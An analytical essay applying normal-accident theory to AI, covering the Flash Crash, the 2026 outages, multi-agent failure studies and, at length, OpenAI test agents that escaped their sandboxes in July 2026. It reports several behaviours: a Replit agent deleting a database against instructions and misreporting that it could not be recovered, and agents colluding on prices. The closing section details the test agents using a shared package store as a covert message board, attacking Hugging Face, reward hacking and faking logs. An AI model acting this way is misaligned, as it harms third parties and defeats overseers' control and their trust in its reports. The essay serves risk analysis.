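On the second premise, Bianchi and colleagues conceded in 2023 that current AI models were not tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. Their version of Perrow's chart puts current AI among complex but loosely coupled systems, where Perrow put universities, and puts only future AI near nuclear plants. Their description is now out of date, because AI agents routinely call other programs and act on the results without waiting for a person.

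Speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. A clerk who makes ten decisions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong makes about one mistake every ten hours, and a colleague has a fair chance of catching it. A program with the same error rate that makes ten decisions a second produces 360 mistakes an hour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes how someone tidying code at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used in training. The model learned to produce the text its trainers least wanted. The harm was trivial, but the effects of this one-character mistake grew overnight because nobody was watching.

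Coupling is still partly a choice, as air traffic control shows. Bianchi and colleagues discuss a proposal to join a language model to a self-driving car, and suggest a screen that asks the passenger to confirm each operation before the car carries it out. Anyone can add such a step, but it takes time, and people usually buy the system to save time. A passenger who has approved two hundred requests may also stop reading them. Maas expects competition to push developers towards less caution, as do Hendrycks and colleagues.

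So the second premise is true of only some uses of AI. Automated trading has almost no slack, while a program that drafts letters for a person to sign has plenty.

### What the system controls

Two of the cases that Bianchi and colleagues cite required very little ability. An automated system in India refused food rations to an applicant, who later starved. Facebook's translation software turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police soon arrested him. In both cases the program was dangerous because officials acted on its output.

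Williams and Yampolskiy state as a general rule that the harm an AI can do is limited by the power people have put under its control. A system's "energy level" is their term for roughly how much damage it could do if it misbehaved. The rule also supports an argument against worrying much about early accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier judgement that failures of narrow AI matter about as much as ordinary cybersecurity failures, while those of AGI would be fundamentally different. On this view, a company hit by a narrow AI failure might lose some data, restore it and carry on. Bianchi and colleagues also thought in 2023 that the systems of the time were unlikely to cause severe destruction or death.

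The comparison with ordinary software failures is fair, but those failures can do serious harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. If AI systems below human level cause accidents that bad, then serious AI accidents do not require human-level ability. The comparison is, however, a reason not to extrapolate from such failures to human extinction.

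The premise that harm doesn't depend on intelligence is also too strong. Ability affects harm indirectly, because people give more capable systems more to control. It can also have a direct effect, because an agent that is good at finding passwords can get into machines that nobody meant it to access. The argument only requires that a system can do serious harm without much intelligence, provided someone has connected it to the right equipment.

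### Many copies and rare combinations

Like Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, the fourth premise means little without an estimate of how often they happen. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Shrivastava and colleagues, who similarly wrote that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

AI differs from nuclear plants here because people can copy it cheaply. With *N* separate installations instead of one, each with the same yearly chance *p*, the earlier formula for at least one accident in *T* years becomes

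1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

Suppose each installation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per year. A single installation then has about a 0.01% chance of an accident in ten years, but 100,000 installations have about a 63% chance of at least one in a single year. Bianchi and colleagues call this property availability and say that it spreads the point of failure across the world.

The formula assumes that installations fail independently, but copies of one model may not. Suppose they all share a flaw, and each year there is a 1-in-100,000 chance of conditions that trigger it everywhere. An accident is then no more likely with 100,000 copies than with one, but it is 100,000 times as large. The expected harm is the same as it would be if the copies failed independently at that rate. But a society can absorb a series of small accidents much more easily than one enormous one, and it can learn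 from the small ones.

The yearly chance of an accident may also rise while the software stays the same. Williams and Yampolskiy borrow the idea of practical drift, in which staff gradually abandon written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. The organisation gets used to working loosely, so nobody has practised for an emergency that requires every part to work closely together. But developers replace AI models every few months, which removes old flaws before rare conditions can expose them and introduces new ones that nobody has had time to find.

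### A coding agent deletes a database

The first real case supports only part of the argument. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary English. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It still ran a command that erased his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent said he could not, but he tried anyway and restored it.

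This was a component failure, in which one part did something it should not have done. The consequences of giving that part write access to live data were predictable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, a fix that did not require a better model.

The case is good evidence for the third premise, because deleting a database takes no more skill than typing a command, but it is poor evidence for the others. The damage was also small and reversible. The most worrying detail is the wrong answer about recovery. Like the light at Three Mile Island, it misled the person in charge about the state of the system during the emergency, and if he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently.

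### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On Thursday, May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling amid worry about Greek government debt. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the next half hour.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. A sale of similar size earlier in the year, for which the company used traders as well as programs that took price into account, had taken more than five hours.

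High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. Their programs trade within fractions of a second and are designed to avoid holding much at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000 contracts. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster because its selling rate was tied to volume.

The danger in that rule is that the fund's own sales can lead it to sell more. Suppose other programs resell each contract *k* times within the minute. Each contract the fund sells then adds 1 + *k* to the volume, and leads the fund's program to sell another 0.09 × (1 + *k*) in the next minute. If *k* is above about ten, that figure exceeds one, and the fund sells more each minute even if no other investor wants to sell. Nobody knows how much of the resale that day was due to the fund. But in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts,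 mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

By then the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped 1.7% in those few seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise.

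Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too far, which was sensible for each firm but left hardly any buyers. For some shares, the only remaining offers to buy or sell were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, at prices such as one cent or $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, but most prices had returned to sensible levels by about three o'clock.

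This is close to a textbook system accident. As far as the regulators could tell, each program did what its owner had set it to do, and the harm came from the programs acting together. It also supports Perrow's point about coupling, since a five-second pause was enough to break the loop.

The cause remains in dispute, however. The exchange's operator objected that the fund accounted for less than 9% of trading while its program ran, so most of the selling came from others. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. If his large orders did contribute, deliberate misuse was part of the cause, although there is no sign that he wanted a crash.

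The Flash Crash shows that interacting programs can cause a serious accident even when none of them has general intelligence, but it doesn't show that adding AI to such a system makes accidents more likely. These programs followed fairly simple rules, and the fund's program was dangerous partly because it was so crude. A cleverer one would have noticed the falling price and slowed down, so the episode might even suggest that AI would make accidents less likely.

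### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of them, published an account of the causes, which ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes at length. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for its gateway servers, the machines that handle traffic to these services. The fix contained a defect that could make a busy server stop responding, but it ran worldwide for over three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines.

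Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that one can take over from the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, the company's email service. Such a switch, called a failover, is routine, but this one increased the load on the gateway and changed its pattern. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was also out of service after an unrelated problem the day before. Lamanna said the lost capacity would have had no effect on its own. The extra load and the lost capacity together set off the defect.

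A safeguard then made the outage worse. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) describes how Microsoft's software automatically redirects requests from failed servers to working ones. Losing 14% of servers increases the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and losing half doubles it, so the next failures come sooner. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive. A separate mechanism that should have contained the failure did not work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

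Engineers also began with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. Email went down at 16:20 UTC. According to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft did not determine until 19:20 that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a surge in traffic. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) puts the email outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and staff had trouble with urgent cancer referrals. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, though such estimates are rough. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

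The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for about four hours. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to Congress on 1 December, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A technician had tried and failed to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On 13 November he forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. This sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the older equipment was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

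In a statement a day before the testimony, L3Harris (2026), the contractor that ran the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre (quoted in WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). The two accounts are compatible, though the FAA and L3Harris each emphasised the cause they would prefer, and Bedford said that the FAA was still evaluating its analysis. On either account, small faults at a remote site combined to disrupt a national network, which Bedford admitted had surprised him.

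#### Whether AI had a part in them

An early Microsoft post called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". According to El Cronista, the company's later report also ruled out the use of AI tools. Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). That was one day after the failure, before investigators had found the cause, so the remark alone is weak evidence. His December explanation is better evidence because it accounts for the failure without any AI. Microsoft sells AI tools to programmers and has a motive to clear them, but its account is detailed and consistent.

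The sources for an indirect role are weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a report in The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had privately explained that week's outages to members of Congress. They reportedly said that AI models had found large numbers of security flaws, and that organisations had overwhelmed their own systems by installing the fixes too fast. The newspaper's sources were three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the story. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, works from the same report, but its headline goes far beyond what the report supports.

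Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said something similar in public. He said the authorities believed the disruptions came from companies patching flaws on a much larger scale than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Patching has increased. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

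But hurried patching is a poor explanation for the two failures with the fullest public accounts. MeriTalk reports that the FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper line due for retirement, not repairing a security flaw. Microsoft's defective fix dated from July and had been running for months. Hurried patching may still explain other outages that week. For instance, the NSA's classified network went down, and officials did not specify why.

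The outages may not have formed an unusual pattern. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received nearly six million from the United States in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year. But over 30 days it counted three major outages, when five would be typical. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading failures had been happening for decades and that these outages had nothing to do with AI-written code. David Woods, who studies complex systems at Ohio State University, was more worried about the trend. He said that organisations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests to go faster, which is the second premise of the argument and does not depend on AI.

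### When an outage counts as an AI accident

A workable rule is to count an accident as an AI accident only if an AI system's behaviour helped cause the harm. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down in the outage only because it depended on the same gateways. It did not help cause the outage, so by this rule the outage was not an AI accident.

The incident would have been an AI accident if an AI tool had written the defective fix in July. People could fairly reply that human programmers often write such defects, and that calling the incident an AI accident does not show whether AI made it more likely. Finding that out would require comparing the error rates of human-written and AI-written code after the same amount of review.

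The reported patching problem is harder to classify. It would be misleading to say the AI models in that story failed, because the flaws they found were real. People then decided how quickly to install the fixes, under pressure from attackers who had similar tools. This resembles what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural cause.

That verdict depends on people making the decision, though. Suppose a bank lets one AI agent search for flaws, another write the fixes and a third install them overnight. An outage caused by too many fixes at once would be an AI accident, even if every agent did its own task correctly. The bank would also have removed the delay in which an engineer might have noticed that the system could not handle so many changes.

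## Failures that arise between AI agents

Testing the bank's three agents one at a time would not reveal what could go wrong when they work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to interact.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. Suppose two self-driving cars meet in a narrow lane. Both need to get past safely, but one company's cars pull over to their left and the other's to their right, so they end up facing each other on the same side. Either rule would have worked if both companies had used it.

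Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two neighbouring farms might each use an agent to manage irrigation from a shared well. Each agent pumps early, because any water it leaves may go to the neighbour. The well runs dry in June, even though both agents pursued their owners' goals. Hammond and colleagues say that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

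Agents collude when they cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The pricing agents of two shops may each learn that the other immediately matches every price cut, and so stop cutting prices. Customers then overpay, although nobody told the agents to fix prices. This is an accident only while neither shopkeeper intends it. A shopkeeper who notices the collusion and lets it continue for the profit is exploiting the customers.

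Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may know different things (information asymmetries) or be unable to make promises that others can rely on (commitment and trust). A small change in one agent, or in the connections between agents, can alter the whole group's behaviour (network effects). Agents that keep adjusting to each other can form feedback loops (destabilising dynamics), as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Competition can favour agents with undesirable behaviour (selection pressures), and a group can acquire abilities or goals that no member has (emergent agency). Attackers also gain new vulnerabilities to exploit (multi-agent security).

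### How errors compound

If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability

*p*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a twenty-step job about 82% of the time, and a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time. To complete the twenty-step job 99% of the time, it can fail at each step only about once in 2,000 attempts.

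The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a failed step. Repairs make a large difference. If something catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the twenty-step job succeeds 98% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent on a long job. In a team, one agent's mistake also reaches the next as an ordinary input, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team gave a confident answer.

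The researchers behind *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of a team's first agent and measured the share of agents that went on to adopt it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. It can spread faster where each agent hears from several others, because repeated exposure raises the chance of adoption. In a simple version of the paper's model, if *k* neighbours hold the error and each has a chance *b* of passing it on, the chance that an agent adopts it is

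1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*

If *b* is 30%, an agent has a 30% chance of picking up the mistake when one neighbour holds it, and about a 66% chance when three do. As in an epidemic, one mistake can spread through the group if each agent that holds it passes it to more than one other on average. The researchers planted the mistake, so the experiment is evidence about how mistakes spread, not about how often they arise.

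### Correlated failure

Adding checkers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss an error only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But three copies of one model may miss nearly the same errors, in which case they will together miss nearly 10%. This tendency of parts to fail on the same cases is called correlated failure. The airliner's three engines failed this way when they all lacked the same seals.

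If only a fifth of each checker's misses are errors that no checker of this type can detect, the three together will still miss just over 2% of errors. Adding more checkers of the same type will not bring the rate below 2%.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. The accuracy result is more worrying, because a company that replaces the models it uses as checkers with better ones may make them less independent.

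Voting among models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote cannot identify which one. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote combined the best model with fourteen weaker ones.

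*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts a number on what extra copies are worth. The models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If *n* estimates all have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Thirty attempts by one model are therefore worth about 1.1. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, at which even thirty models would be worth fewer than two. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no clear sign that models from the same family overlapped more than others, so buying from several companies may achieve less than one would hope.

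Using checkers with different methods may help more. *Theoria* (2026) compared one checker that examined reasoning step by step with two that judged it as a whole. Fifteen problems caused at least one checker to fail, but only two caused all three to fail. The sample is small, and someone still has to decide what to do when the checkers disagree. That decision is easier for a safety check than for a vote, because a single objection can be enough to stop the work until a person has looked at it.

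### What experiments with teams have found

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is the best-known study of failures in teams of agents. Six annotators examined records of seven popular systems working on programming, mathematics and general office tasks, and sorted the failures into fourteen kinds. They rewrote the definitions over several rounds, and their agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then helped extend the work to more than 1,600 records.

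Six of the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, though the tasks differed too much to rank the systems. In the April 2025 version of the paper, poor specification of the task or the roles accounted for 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 37%, and poor checking of the result for 21%. "Misalignment" here includes ignoring another agent's input, withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Better role descriptions and a changed structure improved one software-writing team by 15.6%, but it was still unreliable.

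Cemri and colleagues cite Perrow and conjecture that better models alone will not prevent these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Their data only partly support this. The largest category of failures includes repeating a finished step and not knowing when to stop, which a single agent can also do. The study used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now far behind the best models, so some of the failures may no longer occur.

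*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the missing comparison with single agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget. The table's last column gives the rate of coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments.

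| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | Coordination errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | Not applicable |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a program joins their answers | 37.0% | 0% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 1.8% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 12.4% |

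The hybrid teams had the most kinds of connection and by far the most coordination errors, as one would expect from Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. Yet they completed almost as many tasks as the other teams, so most of these errors cannot have prevented a task from being completed.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. By the averages in the table, independent teams failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

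The effect of a team also depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average when a coordinator or other agents checked the work, so checking helped but most errors remained.

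*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from 2026 that agents can fail as a group. The researchers built fifteen simulated situations, defined failure in advance, and repeated each situation while changing only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom or what an action cost. Seller agents drifted towards keeping prices high even though they had no explicit channel for making a deal. When agents had to share a small supply of cheap computing time, pairs of them moved each other's jobs forward and delayed everyone else's. Warnings against colluding or behaving unfairly often failed to stop the behaviour when it benefited the agents and nothing in the simulation prevented it.

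Agents also failed when they were not competing. In group discussions, the majority view could gradually win even if the moderator initially opposed it and an expert minority disagreed. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of one that a designated authority preferred. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on agents in companies, notes that organisation theorists had anticipated several such patterns, including groupthink. Agents divided work worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They followed clear instructions and worked out their own division when instructions were very vague, but partial instructions interfered with their attempts to adapt.

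These experiments are good evidence that interaction can cause failures by itself, because the agents' roles and goals stayed the same while the conditions changed. They are weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, because Huang and colleagues designed each situation so that a particular failure could occur, and a real market has customers, rivals and regulators who may notice.

Using more capable models may not prevent false agreement. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models completed more tasks. Both findings can be true, since a team of strong models may make fewer mistakes but be worse at noticing them.

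### Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

The critics of Perrow who trusted in better engineering were thinking of valves, seals and written specifications. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *Complex systems are hard to control*, argues that the usual engineering methods are less promising when the parts are neural networks. He regards even a single network as a complex adaptive system, meaning one whose many parts adjust to their surroundings and to one another. Road traffic is an example. A city may build new highways to relieve congestion, but then more people decide to drive and the congestion returns, even though no part of the system has broken.

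Steinhardt discusses problems with three standard engineering methods. Making each part reliable does not control behaviour that appears only in the whole system. Dividing a system into modules works less well if the modules adapt to one another, as he says the branches of the American government have done despite the separation of powers. Redundancy, which engineers usually want, can be a nuisance in neural networks because they often learn several copies of the same function, which makes it harder to understand or change what they do.

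One reader objected that the argument is partly circular, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand or control. The reader added that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, whereas people can usually try again and learn from the result. Steinhardt also does not consider how American government would have fared without separation of powers. These criticisms are fair, but he can still make the more modest claim that a first repair will often have unexpected effects.

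Steinhardt concedes that artificial neurons, unlike drivers or companies, are not agents that adapt for themselves. He also says that the worst problems of complex adaptive systems, resistance to change and goals that nobody chose, are not yet common in neural networks. The first concession matters less for a team of agents, because its members respond to one another, as the seller agents did. His argument is therefore stronger for groups than for the single networks he mainly had in mind.

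His own suggestions include using a greater variety of models, because developers tend to deploy many copies of the same one. He adds that models with different goals may check one another, but competition between them may also produce a worse result for everyone, a possibility that calculations of correlated failure leave out.

### How much a checkpoint helps

A sceptic can point out that hardly any of these failures hurt anyone. Cemri and colleagues count every missed objective as a failure, including a program that does not run. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes their fourteen kinds of failure as task-level. Its own software searched 600 of the records for one way that agents can interfere with each other through shared data, and found no cases. A team of agents that fails at most of its tasks may even be fairly safe, because nobody will trust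 it with anything important.

The 86.7% failure rate measures how often teams of agents failed at test tasks, not how often they caused accidents. Such tests can also miss harm, because a team may do damage while succeeding at its task. The seller agents that kept prices high did well by the measure their owners cared about. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is hard to classify as only a failure to finish a task.

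Some evidence also comes from live systems. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with working agents and documented their weaknesses in eleven case studies. Because the researchers were trying to break the agents, these cases are better evidence of what an attacker could do than of what would go wrong without an attacker.

The sceptic also argues that a checkpoint restores the slack that agents remove. A coordinator can inspect each result before passing it on, or a person can approve each action before it takes effect. The 22.7% figure shows that a coordinator's value is limited, and correlated failure limits it further if the coordinator runs on the same model as the agents it checks. Human reviewers have different blind spots from the agents, but they are slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the risk that agents act faster,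 and on a larger scale, than people can meaningfully review. It also warns that an agent tends to assume that a request from another agent has been approved, and that no single record may show everything a group is doing.

Suppose a team of AI agents takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can check 120 an hour, or 12%. That may be enough if the reviewer sees only the actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or sending money, and there are fewer than 120 of these an hour. Reviewing these actions is a strong defence against component failures, and would probably have saved Jason Lemkin's database.

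Reviewing actions one at a time is a weaker defence against system accidents, because each action may look harmless by itself. A reviewer at the bank who examined each fix separately could correctly approve every one and still allow the outage. A limit on the number of fixes per night would have prevented the outage, even if nobody had understood how the fixes would interact. Such a limit loosens the coupling directly, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash.

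## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account based largely on the agents' own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

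### A test with broken tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other route. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on isolation. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access.

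Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. This was an oversight by ExploitGym's creators, and Wijk and colleagues report that the creators estimate it affects 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That share is lower than the creators' estimate, so if the estimate is right, models must have solved some of the impossible tasks by cheating. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

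Agents in all the sandboxes installed software from the same internal store of software packages, a product called Artifactory. It did not hide one user's activity from other users, and an agent could leave a message there by creating a folder with the message as its name.

### Two months of signals

Agents had begun leaving messages in the store during training in May. On 12 May an agent working on a task unrelated to hacking left a note asking other agents to upload a missing protein database file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw an agent using this message board.

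On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. The next day a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming in the complaint that the company took the activity to be part of the evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

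Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service. This time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt the store, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, the memo about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse never left the company that needed to act on it.

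### The attack and its detection

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Late that evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board to ask for help. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

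The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of whom passed on parts of the work. They developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's plan, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon the agents were running their own commands on the company's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of its servers. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports that California's complaint counts 17,600 actions against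 Hugging Face over two and a half days. Infobae gives the same count for 9 to 16 July, whereas OpenAI dates the intrusion itself to 11–13 July.

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

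OpenAI discovered its role in the attack only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in later test runs set off an alert by taking over parts of its research infrastructure. In one case they used key material that earlier agents had left in the store. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in.

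### What the agents were looking for

A day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described it as a plot to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI also reported that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had concluded from a research paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check the record of each agent's work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would help. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It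 classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first night and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

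Both accounts describe reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not want. The difference between them matters because a method of fooling the scorer would help with every task, while a stolen answer helps with only one.

Agents also worked on falsifying records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found unless they received records other than those logs. In both reports, the agents were nearly always trying to fool automated scoring, and there is little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

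### Limits of the outside inquiry

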